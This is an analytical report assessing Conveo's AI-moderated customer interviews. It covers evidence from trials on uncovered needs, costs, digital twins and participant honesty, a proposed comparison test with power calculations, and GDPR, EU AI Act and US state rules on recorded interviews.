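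The comparison with fixed-question interviews is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to groups. With 24 interviews each, the AI moderator uncovered 47% more needs than the fixed questions did. This is much better evidence that follow-up questions help than Conveo's undefined percentages of "insights".

Three needs came up only in the human-moderated interviews, while 52 came up only in the AI-moderated ones. Much of that difference comes from sample size, since 139 people have far more chances to mention something unusual than 24 do.

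### Are there really 252 needs?

Four of the ten most common needs on the list are about cost:

- "Access to affordable window and door replacement options" (59 mentions)
- "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" (43)
- "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" (37)
- "Assured of the cost-effectiveness of the window replacement" (31)

A product manager would treat these as one need, or two at most. The most frequent need unique to the AI moderator, "Preference for quality and price balance", is also hard to tell apart from them.

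Duplicates like these inflate the count more in a large sample than in a small one. A few interviews may contain only one wording of the wish for a fair price, while 139 interviews will probably contain all four. Some of the AI moderator's lead of 238 to 109 therefore probably comes from counting the same needs again in different words. Duplicates distort the comparison at 24 interviews much less, because both groups had the same number of interviews.

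Earlier research also suggests that the list splits needs too finely. Griffin and Hauser used a model based on 30 interviews about coolers, picnic baskets and similar products to estimate that 24 interviews would uncover about 87% of all needs. In the windows trial, 24 human-moderated interviews uncovered only 43% of the 252 needs on the list.

Shorter interviews and a different product could explain part of that gap. The reading was also less thorough, since GPT-4o read each interview once, while Griffin and Hauser had seven analysts or teams, each of which found only 54% of the needs on average. A total of 252 is not unreasonable, since the study of coolers produced 220 after the researchers removed redundant entries. But professional analysts usually reduce their lists to between 80 and 120, according to Timoshenko and colleagues.

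The instructions to GPT-4o caused a different problem. They included three examples of well-written needs, and one of them, "Confident the new windows will lower my energy bills", appears word for word among the ten most common needs, with 39 mentions. Many homeowners care about energy bills, but the model seems to have copied the example's wording and may also have applied it to people who said something vaguer.

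Timoshenko and colleagues found that a model trained on needs written by professionals did at least as well as analysts and substantially better than general models. Deng and colleagues used a general model with examples in its instructions. A buyer who wants a list of needs should ask whether the vendor has trained its model for this task, and should have someone merge duplicate needs before counting them.

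### What each need cost

The interviews cost an average of $19 per unique need with the AI moderator, $27 with static interviews and $36 with human moderators. These averages don't show how quickly the cost of finding each additional need rises once the obvious ones have been found.

| Interviews | Cost | New needs | Cost per new need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 with the AI moderator | $800 | 111.5 | $7 |
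| Other 115 with the AI moderator | $3,833 | 126.5 | $30 |
| All 139 with the AI moderator | $4,633 | 238 | $19 |
| All 24 with human moderators | $3,920 | 109 | $36 |

Over the first 24 interviews, each need the AI moderator found cost a fifth as much as one found by a human interviewer, because each interview cost a fifth as much and produced about the same number of needs. After that, each additional need cost about four times as much as the early ones. If half of the later needs were duplicates, each distinct one would cost about $61.

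The later interviews may still be worth paying for. Griffin and Hauser describe how the Japanese company Kao developed Attack, a concentrated laundry detergent, to meet the need for a product that takes up less storage space. Few customers mention needs like this because they don't expect anyone to meet them. Spending another $3,833 on interviews would easily be worthwhile if they uncovered one such need, but not if they uncovered only 126 variations on price and quality. The building company wasn't asked which needs were new to it or useful, so the trial's count of needs can't show whether the extra interviews were worth the money.

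The six interviews that never took place in the human group make little difference to this comparison. Even if each had produced seven needs that nobody had mentioned, the human total would have reached only about 151.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of analysis. Griffin and Hauser cite a large American company whose staff spent more than 250 hours observing, reading and summarising 30 interviews, or more than eight hours per interview. At that rate, 24 interviews take 200 hours and 139 take almost 1,160. A company that wants its own staff to study every interview would spend many times more on analysis than it saved by using the AI moderator. Large numbers of cheap interviews make sense only if software does most of the reading, so the checks on coding and quotations matter a great deal.

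Deng and colleagues warn that the results could differ for cheap products and sensitive subjects. Someone choosing detergent may have less to say than someone who has just replaced their windows, because window buyers spend a lot, compare suppliers and remember their reasons. The participants had also agreed to record spoken answers, so the results may not hold for customers who dislike talking to a machine.

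### Digital twins built from the interviews

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and used to predict that person's answers. If the twins were accurate, a company could interview 139 customers once and then test every new advertisement on their twins at almost no cost.

Deng and colleagues used a small version of Google's Gemini to build a twin of each participant in the AI-moderated and static groups. They left out the human-moderated group because it was too small. Each participant had rated two mail advertisements and two television commercials on five statements, such as "I like this mailer overall", and had ranked two sets of three marketing claims. The researchers gave each twin the same material without the participant's reactions and had it predict them.

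The researchers scored the ratings with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ 4)

The ratings ran from 1 to 5, so the largest possible error was 4. If a participant answered 5 and the twin predicted 4, the accuracy was 0.75.

| Twin's information | Accuracy | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only, AI-moderated group | 0.731 | 1.08 |
| Demographics and AI-moderated interview | 0.743 | 1.03 |
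| Demographics only, static group | 0.726 | 1.10 |
| Demographics and static interview | 0.742 | 1.03 |

An accuracy of 0.743 means that predictions missed by about one point on average on a five-point scale, not that three out of four were right. A twin that answered 3 every time would score 0.70 if people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5. Adding the interview transcripts improved the predictions by only about a twentieth of a point, and part of that gain may come from questionnaires on shopping habits and attitudes to possessions, which the researchers added at the same time.

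The follow-up questions made no measurable difference to the twins' accuracy, although people said over 50% more in AI-moderated interviews than in static ones. For predicting ratings, a company could use fixed questions without losing accuracy.

The interviews did help the twins rank participants. For the 12 rating questions where the comparison could be calculated, the researchers compared the twins' ranking of participants with the ranking based on participants' own ratings. A score of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Twins with interviews scored about 0.20, and twins with only demographics about 0.03. The twins' answers therefore gave a slight indication of who would like an advertisement more than others, but were poor predictions of anyone's actual rating.

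### Why the twins were wrong

Deng and colleagues identified two sources of error. One was that the interview often lacked the information needed for the prediction. For example, an hour-long interview about pouring detergent would not reveal whether a woman finds a particular commercial funny.

The twins also reasoned differently from the people they represented. A 72-year-old participant preferred windows that reduce draughts to windows that last 30 years, because the benefit would be immediate. The participant's twin chose the long-lasting windows. It sensibly but wrongly inferred from the participant's account of rotted frames that they would want things that don't need replacing.

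Twins gave more analytical reasons than people did, especially about pictures and video. Direct reactions to what they saw or heard made up 15% of people's reasons but under 3% of the twins'. Predictions were more accurate when a twin's explanation resembled the person's own. But that doesn't prove better reasoning would fix the predictions, since a twin that happens to choose the right answer will naturally give more similar reasons for it.

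An example of a similar reaction helped most. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787 when the researchers gave the twin a person's response to one commercial and had it predict their response to the other, and likewise for the two mailers. This increase was nearly four times the gain from adding the AI-moderated interview to the demographics. A company that wants twins to judge its advertisements should therefore show participants a few old ones during the interview and record their reactions.

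### Other evidence on twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate analysis, in which adding 500 of a person's own answers lowered accuracy from 0.765 to 0.757.

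Park, Zou and colleagues got more encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They had an AI moderator interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and background. AI twins given the interviews matched 69.4% of the answers, against 60.4% for twins given only demographics. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, which is a reasonable ceiling for the twins' accuracy.

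The difference is probably mainly due to what the interviews covered. Park and colleagues asked people about their lives, families and views, and then predicted their answers on the same broad subjects. They removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The interviews didn't improve predictions of how people played games for real money.

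Longer interviews also added little. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Twins from written surveys did as well as twins from interviews, which fits the windows trial, where follow-up questions made no difference.

Twins may be more useful for estimating what a whole group thinks. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends them most for overall patterns of answers, particularly when a question has few options and most people agree, and least for predicting individuals. Twins did worse on questions that depend on lived experience, such as what it is like to pour from a refill pouch. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

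### The "digital consumer twin"

The "digital consumer twin" that Kees Kruythoff called for in Conveo's funding announcement would instead be a continuously updated picture of a brand's customers and their needs. An archive of interviews with real customers could provide that, and the windows trial suggests that an AI moderator can conduct those interviews cheaply.

Conveo also offers AI agents that answer questions from its consumer data, but they have to predict the answer when the interviews never covered the subject. Suppose a manager asks whether customers will like a new commercial for the refill pouch. If customers have already watched it in an interview, the agent can quote them and link to the recordings. Otherwise it can only guess, much as the twins did when they missed by a point on a five-point scale.

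A buyer should insist that the software label such guesses clearly and not present them as something customers said. Guessing is often unnecessary because real reactions are cheap to collect. At the trial's prices, showing the commercial to ten customers in AI-moderated interviews would cost $333.

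## Other comparisons with human interviewers, and how a buyer can run one

Deng and colleagues recruited their human-moderated group separately, so differences between the participants may explain part of their results. Two smaller experiments randomly assigned people to software or a human interviewer. Neither closely matches Conveo's product, because one used typed chat and in the other, human interviewers read out questions that software had written.

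### Forty-one students in a chat window

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) asked university students about times they had needed help with their studies. Twenty students chatted with an AI moderator and 21 with one of two people who had some training in qualitative interviewing but were not experts. All the interviews used the same guide and messaging window, and the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

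| Average per interview | AI moderator | Human moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specific detail, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance to the question, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI moderator collected 65% more text in about the same time, mainly because it wrote its questions much faster. It would lose most of that advantage in a spoken interview, where a human moderator can reply almost at once. In the windows trial, which used speech, people said more to the human moderators than to the software.

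The AI moderator also kept asking questions until it reached the guide's limit of 44 in seven of its 20 interviews, and five students pressed the skip button a total of 22 times. Nobody skipped a question from a human. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less awkward, or that the later probes felt repetitive, but five people are too few to tell.

Two coders scored a sample of the answers without being told who had asked the questions. Answers to human interviewers scored slightly higher for specific detail. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a true lead of up to 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The relevance scores show only that nearly everyone stayed on topic.

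The results leave out four AI-moderated interviews from the first day, when the software repeated questions and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The team then fixed the system, but a buyer who had paid for those interviews would count them as failures. But the language model was far smaller than those on commercial platforms, and the team had not trained it for interviewing, so more capable software might well have done better.

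Gårdhus and colleagues describe the same experiment in their paper on the AInterviewer system, with slightly different numbers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Earlier academic work mostly tested models that are now old. According to Guven and colleagues, Chopra and Haaland (2023) used two early versions of GPT-4, and Wuttke and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Geiecke and Jaravel updated their 2024 paper in November 2025 and added two large Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. They did not compare AI-led interviews with human-led ones.

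### People reading out the software's questions

In the other experiment, Patrick Duong and Billy Sung of Curtin University randomly assigned 60 people to discuss fast fashion with software or with a person. Glaut, which sells AI-moderated interviews, reports the results in *AI Moderated Research on Research*. Its platform generated the questions for both groups, and the human interviewers only read them out. This isolates the effect of talking to a person, but it leaves out the skill clients pay a professional interviewer for, choosing the next question.

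Participants rated their connection to the human interviewers at 5.83 on average, against 4.64 for the software. Facial analysis detected joy about three times as often with a person. Their hearts also beat 9% faster with a person, which Glaut interprets as engagement, though nerves could have the same effect.

Participants gave both kinds of interviewer similar ratings for trust and for their own willingness to share sensitive information. But 60 people are too few to show that the two are equivalent, and ratings of willingness don't show what anyone disclosed, so Glaut goes too far in concluding that AI moderation gives equivalent results when the aim is to gather rich, honest answers at scale.

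### What other testers noticed

People can like an AI-moderated interview and still prefer a human. Of the 66 people whose submissions Gheyi and colleagues analysed, 91% rated the experience positively and 89% would do it again. When asked which interviewer they would choose, 38% leaned towards a human, 20% leaned towards an AI, and the rest chose the midpoint. Participants' most common complaints were generic questions and limited sensitivity to their answers. The researchers had no human-moderated group and collected AI-written summaries instead of transcripts, so they couldn't compare the quality of the answers.

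He Zhang and colleagues at Penn State studied the questions an AI interviewer asks. As UX Tigers reports, they gave a GPT-4o voice bot an interview outline and short instructions, had it interview 15 people and classified all 428 of its turns. Only 4.9% of the turns probed deeper, an average of between one and two per interview. The bot also asked several questions at once, against its instructions, and praised participants in ways that could influence their answers. The researchers deliberately kept the setup minimal, so a vendor's product should do better, but the results show that the quality of the interviews depends heavily on the vendor's own work.

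The consultancy Nielsen Norman Group tried two other products, Marvin and UserFlix, with ten research professionals in eight countries. According to thehuman2ai's *NN/g publishes AI interviewer study results* (2026), the firm found AI interviewers suitable for product feedback, recruitment screening, interviews in several languages and structured studies that need consistency. It advised against using them for exploratory research and high-stakes decisions. Because the participants were researchers, who are good at spotting a tool's faults, the results don't show how ordinary shoppers would respond.

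### Are people more honest with software?

Van Hove told McGregor that people are usually unwilling to give a human interviewer negative feedback, "but they'll be honest with AI". In support, Achrekar cites Conveo's own data, in which 83% of participants say they are at least as open with its software as with a person. She says this reduces social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good to the listener.

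The figure combines two different answers, and Conveo doesn't publish them separately. Both of these invented results would produce 83%:

| | More open with AI | Equally open | Less open with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result for Conveo | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Bad result for Conveo | 5% | 78% | 17% |

In the second case, more than three times as many people would be less open with the software as would be more open.

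To answer the question, participants also have to judge their own honesty. Someone who falsely told an AI moderator that she always measures her detergent is unlikely to correct herself on the feedback form. Participants may be comparing the software with a human interview they have never had. The 83% is still reasonable evidence that most people who complete these interviews don't feel inhibited, but it doesn't show that they tell the truth.

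Conveo has a plausible explanation for why people might tell an AI interviewer more. In the company's account of a "confessional effect", presented in Insight Platforms' *The Messy Fridge Problem*, people open up because they are alone with a device and know that no person is listening. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a 2025 review of AI voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that people may admit more in automated surveys than to human interviewers, especially on sensitive topics.

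But much of that research predates chatbots that hold a conversation. The same review cites Rhim and colleagues, who found that more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more but also slightly increased social desirability bias. People may try to impress software that behaves more like a person. Conveo's participants also record video that the brand's staff may watch later, so they still have a human audience.

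People can be too agreeable with software as well. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Sepulvado (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people to text chatbots that asked follow-up questions and labelled their answers during the conversation. The answers were more detailed, but respondents' tendency to agree slightly increased the number of wrong labels. If an AI moderator asks "So the pouch leaks?", a customer may say yes just as she would to a person.

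*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults discussed immigration and tariffs. A chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions got more information from people than a standard survey did, but it may also have influenced their views. A brand that wants people to rate how likely they are to buy a product should therefore ask for the rating before the AI moderator probes their reasons.

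Honesty also depends on what the speaker stands to gain. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on research showing that AI interviews change how job candidates behave and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate. Someone who gets paid for claiming to use refill pouches has a similar reason to exaggerate.

People may well criticize a product more freely to an AI moderator, since there is no person to offend. Conveo could test this by randomly assigning people to its software or a human interviewer and comparing what they say with a record of what they did. Until it does, buyers have little reason to pay extra for the promise of more honest answers.

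### How many insights come from probes?

In 2025, Conveo credited follow-up questions with more than half of valuable insights. It now claims a larger share, which Achrekar gives as "70-90%" at the top of her article and "over 70%" further down.

Even the highest figures may reflect little more than the number of probes. At Conveo's deepest setting, the AI moderator asks two to five follow-ups for each main question, so 67% to 83% of all answers are replies to probes. If every answer were equally likely to contain an insight, probes would produce about the share of insights that Conveo advertises without being any better than the questions in the guide.

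The percentages also don't show what the client would have missed without the probes. The woman with the detergent might have mentioned the spills later, when the guide asked how she does her laundry, but Conveo would credit the probe because she mentioned them in reply to it. Only a comparison with fixed-question interviews can show how much would have come up anyway. In the windows trial, an average interview produced 7.5 customer needs with the AI moderator and 5.0 with fixed questions, so about a third of the needs depended on the moderator. That is a worthwhile gain, but roughly half of what a reader would infer from Conveo's "over 70%".

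Achrekar also says that answers are three to four times longer than in static surveys. Speaking instead of typing could explain the whole difference. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. An AI moderated every interview, but spoken answers had 3.4 times as many words as typed ones. Spoken answers produced only 28% more thematic codes, so most of the extra words added no new theme. Participants said they were about equally willing to open up either way, but 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

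### The critics' case

Simon Shaw told McGregor that good qualitative research is "relational, reflective, and nonlinear". He objects that AI moderation extracts information without building a relationship, which he thinks limits how well it can build trust, understand emerging cultural themes or find out what people really feel.

The Curtin experiment supports only half of Shaw's argument. People felt less connected to the software, but they said they were just as willing to disclose things. But talking about fast fashion or replacing windows doesn't require much trust. Shaw's argument is strongest for subjects like debt, illness and family conflict, which none of these experiments covered.

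Van Hove, Conveo's co-founder, replied that the company never intended to replace human interviewers and that the benefits become obvious in larger projects. This doesn't answer Shaw, since interviews can be shallow whether or not they replace anyone. Van Hove told McGregor that being better than a human is "just not possible", but in Conveo's marketing Achrekar says an AI moderator does match a human's depth and may go further in some respects. She cites the share of insights that came from probes and the length of answers compared with static surveys, neither of which involves a human moderator.

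In Greenbook's *AI Moderation in Market Research* (2026), Lauren McCluskey, a qualitative research consultant, accepts that AI can reach "quite a bit of depth" but says the craft lies in deciding whether to ask the next question at all. The seven interviews that ran to 44 questions illustrate this well. McCluskey also admits that fear underlies much of her profession's resistance, and consultants, like Conveo, have a commercial interest in what buyers choose.

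### How to run a test

None of these experiments shows how well Conveo would interview the detergent maker's own customers. The detergent maker can find out by running 20 human-moderated and 20 AI-moderated interviews, which would cost about $3,900, excluding analysis, at the prices in the windows trial.

1. Choose a real decision. The company might have to choose between redesigning the spout, cutting the price and testing the seals. It should write down beforehand which findings would favour each option.
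2. Write one guide. Both kinds of moderator get the same objectives, the same time limit and the same freedom to probe. The company should use at least two human moderators of the standard it normally hires, or the test will mostly compare the software with one person.
3. Recruit 40 people who accept either method, and only then assign them at random. All of them should book an appointment, even for the AI moderator, so that no-shows affect both groups.
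4. Fix the main measure and the rules for excluding interviews before anyone sees a transcript. The number of different customer needs per interview, after merging duplicates, is a reasonable choice.
5. Give the transcripts, in random order and without labels, to two coders who don't know which method produced them.
6. Have two analysts each write a recommendation from one set of interviews, without seeing the other set. The manager who has to decide reads both without knowing which is which.

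Material's *When To Apply AI Moderation to UXR* compares AI and human moderators in interviews about concepts for a financial product, using the same guide. Participants tired sooner with the AI, so the human sessions could run slightly longer. Material included twice as many AI-moderated participants to partly make up for the difference, and acknowledges that the comparison was imperfect. A buyer can avoid this problem by setting the same maximum length for both and treating early fatigue as a finding. The buyer should also report every failed interview, including any in which the software breaks down.

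Hiding the method from the coders is hard. In the student experiment, coders could have guessed it from the style of the questions. Removing timestamps and stock phrases such as "I understand" helps. When the coders have finished, they can guess which method produced each transcript. If a coder guesses 27 or more of the 40 correctly, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the company should treat that coder's scores with caution.

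The company needs one main measure because each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Guven and colleagues made nine comparisons and adjusted their results for this. Without an adjustment, nine independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of showing at least one difference when none exists.

Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. To check whether participants answer honestly, the company could recruit them through a supermarket's loyalty scheme and, with their permission, compare their answers with their purchases. If the records showed that ten people in each group had stopped buying pouches, the company could compare how many told the AI moderator with how many told the human one.

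### What 20 interviews per group can detect

A test of this size will probably expose common faults, such as the AI moderator asking a badly leading question in one interview out of ten.

It is much worse at measuring differences between the methods. Suppose ten of the 20 people with a human moderator mention spills. At least 17 of the 20 with the AI moderator would have to mention them for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. Even a difference of 80% to 50%, or 16 people to ten, would not be significant.

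For the number of needs per interview, the answer depends on how much interviews vary. If the standard deviation is three needs, which is an assumption, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.7 needs. The table compares this with the average differences in the windows trial:

| True difference per interview | Example | Interviews per group for an 80% chance of detecting it |
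|---|---|---|
| 2.7 needs | | 20 |
| 2.5 needs | AI moderator against fixed questions | 24 |
| 0.4 needs | AI moderator against human moderators | Almost 900 |

If the two groups have the same average, the company still can't conclude that the methods are equally good. The margin of error would be about 1.9 needs either way, so the AI moderator could be missing a quarter of what a human would find. Suppose the company would accept losing up to 1.5 needs per interview in return for the lower price. If the methods are equally good, it would need about 63 interviews per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than that, which would cost about $12,400.

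A cheaper way to improve the test is to add more AI-moderated interviews. Another 20 would cost about $670 and reduce the margin of error from 1.9 needs to about 1.6. The company should then compare the average number of needs per interview, because the larger group will produce a longer list of needs.

Lists of themes that only one method found are especially misleading. If one customer in ten would mention a theme to either kind of moderator, there is a 21% chance that it comes up in only one of the two groups. With 20 such themes, about four would look unique to one method even if the methods were identical. A vendor or a human moderator could easily present those four as discoveries.

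The two recommendations may therefore be more useful than the counts. If the human interviews point to a new spout and the AI-moderated ones to a lower price, the company should check the recordings to see whether the AI moderator asked people who complained about the price how they poured the detergent. If it didn't, the company can correct the guide and interview another 20 people for about $670. That costs far less than a price cut, which wouldn't stop customers from spilling the detergent.

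## Consent, privacy and the rules on recorded interviews

After its test interviews, the detergent maker would have recordings of 40 people's faces, voices and perhaps homes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has the main responsibility for these recordings. A supplier that handles data on the controller's behalf is a processor. Conveo's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), its standard privacy contract, makes the client the controller and Conveo the processor. The detergent maker would therefore need a legal basis for the study, usually consent, and would have to handle participants' requests to delete their recordings.

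Under the contract, American clients sign with Conveo's Delaware company, British clients with its UK company and everyone else with Conveo.AI BV in Antwerp.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which sells an AI system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Conveo is the provider, and a company that runs its own study with Conveo is the deployer. A brand that hires a research agency and lets the agency choose the software is probably not a deployer.

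### Which AI rules apply in December 2026

EU lawmakers postponed some of the Act's rules in July 2026, but the duties to inform participants started on schedule.

| Rule | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
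| Marking AI-generated content from systems sold before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | No |

The last date comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

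A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A detergent maker with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

### What to tell people before the interview

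Conveo must design its software so that participants know they are talking to AI from the first interaction. For voice systems, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend an explicit spoken statement at the start. A line in the terms and conditions, a special tone or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

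The Act has an exception for cases where it's obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits it to those where almost no doubt remains. A vendor might argue that people who signed up for an AI-moderated interview already know an AI will interview them. The Act's exemption for scientific research is also hard for market researchers to use, because it covers only systems that serve no other purpose, and Conveo sells its software commercially.

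The GDPR requires more information when the recording starts, including who controls the data, why they want it, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. A notice for the pouch study could begin like this:

> You will talk to an AI, not a person. Acme Laundry is running this study to improve its packaging. We will record your voice and, if you turn on your camera, your video. Our research team and Conveo, which supplies the software, can watch the recording. We will delete it after 12 months. You can skip any question, stop at any time or ask us to delete your answers. Please keep other people and private papers out of view.

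A full privacy notice, one click away, would add the legal basis, any transfers outside Europe and contact details. The 12 months are only an example, since the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. In its policy, Conveo promises only to keep data as long as necessary, so the client has to choose a deletion date.

Naming the brand at the start can bias a study, because participants who know it is for Acme may be kinder about its pouches. Conveo's contract says that, as an exception, Conveo acts as controller for its own obligations during data collection, and tells participants about the transfer of that role after the interview. This might help a brand stay anonymous until the end. But a contract can't change who decides why the study takes place, and the GDPR requires that participants be told who the controller is when their data is collected. A client that wants to hide its name needs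 legal advice on the particular study.

### Recordings, biometric data and emotions

Under the GDPR, a video of a recognisable person is personal data but not automatically biometric data. The stricter rules for sensitive data apply when software processes a face or voice to identify someone uniquely. Conveo's *Privacy policy* (2024) says that the company does not do this by default, but that it offers optional fraud checks that may use biometric signals to detect repeat participants. A client that turns these on will probably need participants' explicit consent and a way for those who refuse the checks to take part.

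Both laws apply to Conveo's emotion analysis even if it is "non-identifying" and runs only when the client enables it, as the policy says. An emotion tag linked to a moment in someone's video is information about that person, and the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data can identify anyone. Software that infers anger from a face or voice is therefore emotion recognition under the Act. Software that infers it from the transcript alone is not, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

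The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education does not cover consumer research. CMS gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. A buyer should therefore turn off emotion recognition before using the same platform to interview its own staff or school pupils.

Where the ban does not apply, the deployer must inform everyone the software analyses. The Commission applies this duty to analysis after the interview as well, so tagging recordings later, as Conveo does, does not exempt the deployer. The notice for the pouch study would need another sentence, such as "Software will also try to infer your emotions from your face and voice."

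In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission treats all permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and doubts its reliability. From December 2027, providers of such systems will have to manage and document risks, among other duties, and deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. Under the Act's transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market generally have to meet these requirements only if their design changes significantly. Conveo's existing feature might be covered by this rule, so a client signing a contract that runs into 2028 should ask how Conveo intends to comply.

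### Skipping, stopping and turning off the camera

Consent means little if participants can't easily change their minds. A human interviewer can notice when someone looks uncomfortable and offer to move on. An AI moderator needs a visible skip button and an instruction to accept a refusal without probing. Some students in Guven and colleagues' experiment used such a button.

Researchers should make the camera optional unless they need to see a task, and collect video only for that task. In the pouch study, participants could answer most questions by voice and turn on the camera only while pouring the detergent. Researchers would then have fewer recordings of kitchens and families to protect.

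One notice that the moderator is an AI is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including conversations with children or people in distress. It also expects the software to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. For a study about debt or illness, the interview guide should set out when the moderator stops and offers a person's contact details.

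### Deletion, clips and later use

Conveo's policy lets participants request deletion of their recordings, and Conveo forwards requests from Europeans to the client. Fulfilling a request involves the original video and any transcript, translation, theme labels, generated summaries or clips in slides that the client has. Sharing clips through links that the client can disable is safer than letting colleagues download them.

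When the contract ends, Conveo will return or delete the data, whichever the client prefers, and destroy remaining backups within four weeks where technically possible. This gives little protection to participants in a programme that runs for years, such as StoryLines. The client should set a deletion date for each interview instead of waiting for the contract to end.

Conveo promises not to use videos for marketing without explicit consent. But under its policy, someone who was paid for a video and later withdraws that consent loses the right to payment, and Conveo may ask for the money back. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires that people can withdraw consent without detriment. A buyer can avoid the problem by paying for the interview unconditionally and negotiating a separate, paid licence with anyone it wants to show in an advertisement.

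Interviews also remain searchable after a study ends, and Conveo says the client's teams can search them through other software they already use. A woman who agreed to discuss refill pouches might not expect the sales department to watch footage of her kitchen two years later. The notice should mention such reuse, and the client should restrict who can open the recordings, since most teams need only the findings.

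Achrekar writes that "continuous learning from each study" improves the platform's understanding of context. This could mean a better archive for one client or a model that learns from every client's participants. The contract limits Conveo to processing that is strictly necessary for the agreement, which suggests the archive, but a prospective client should ask for an explicit ban on training shared models with its recordings. It should also ask what happens if another company buys Conveo, since the privacy policy allows disclosure of personal information in a merger or sale.

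The AI Act's rules on marking generated content also affect reports. The European Commission says providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated summaries but need not mark transcripts or ordinary translations. The moderator's synthetic voice also counts as generated content. The Commission exempts unstored live output when marking it is not technically feasible, but that exemption would not cover interviews in which Conveo records the moderator's voice.

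### American state laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend partly on where participants live. Illinois has the strictest well-known law on biometric data. Before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release, which can be electronic. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A study that violated the law with 100 people in Illinois could cost the company $100,000 to $500,000 before legal fees.

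That law probably doesn't cover an ordinary video recording. It might cover software that maps a face to infer emotions or detect repeat participants, though lawyers still disagree about whether the data must be capable of identifying someone. Texas also requires companies to give notice and get consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

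Federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one party agrees, while California and several other states require everyone's consent for private conversations. A participant's clear consent covers her own answers but not anything her husband says in the background. The simplest rule for a national study is to get consent from everyone whose voice is recorded.

Conveo's standard privacy contract defines data protection legislation as the GDPR and Belgian law, even for American clients. A company that interviews people in Illinois or California should negotiate additional terms.

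### The industry's own code

The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global research industry association, revised their joint code for market research in 2025. Under the code, researchers should keep people responsible for work that uses AI and be open about their methods, including how they used AI. The code also separates research from marketing, so an interview clip should not appear in an advertisement without separate permission.

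For the pouch study, a named researcher should approve the guide, watch a sample of recordings and sign off on the findings. The report should disclose that an AI asked the questions and coded the answers, and describe what people checked.

The code is self-regulatory, so ESOMAR can discipline its members and ultimately expel them, but it can't fine a company or order it to delete recordings. A buyer who wants the code to be enforceable should write it into the contract. Conveo's head of research, Niels Schillewaert, is a former president of ESOMAR, which suggests the company knows the code well.

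### What Conveo's compliance claims prove

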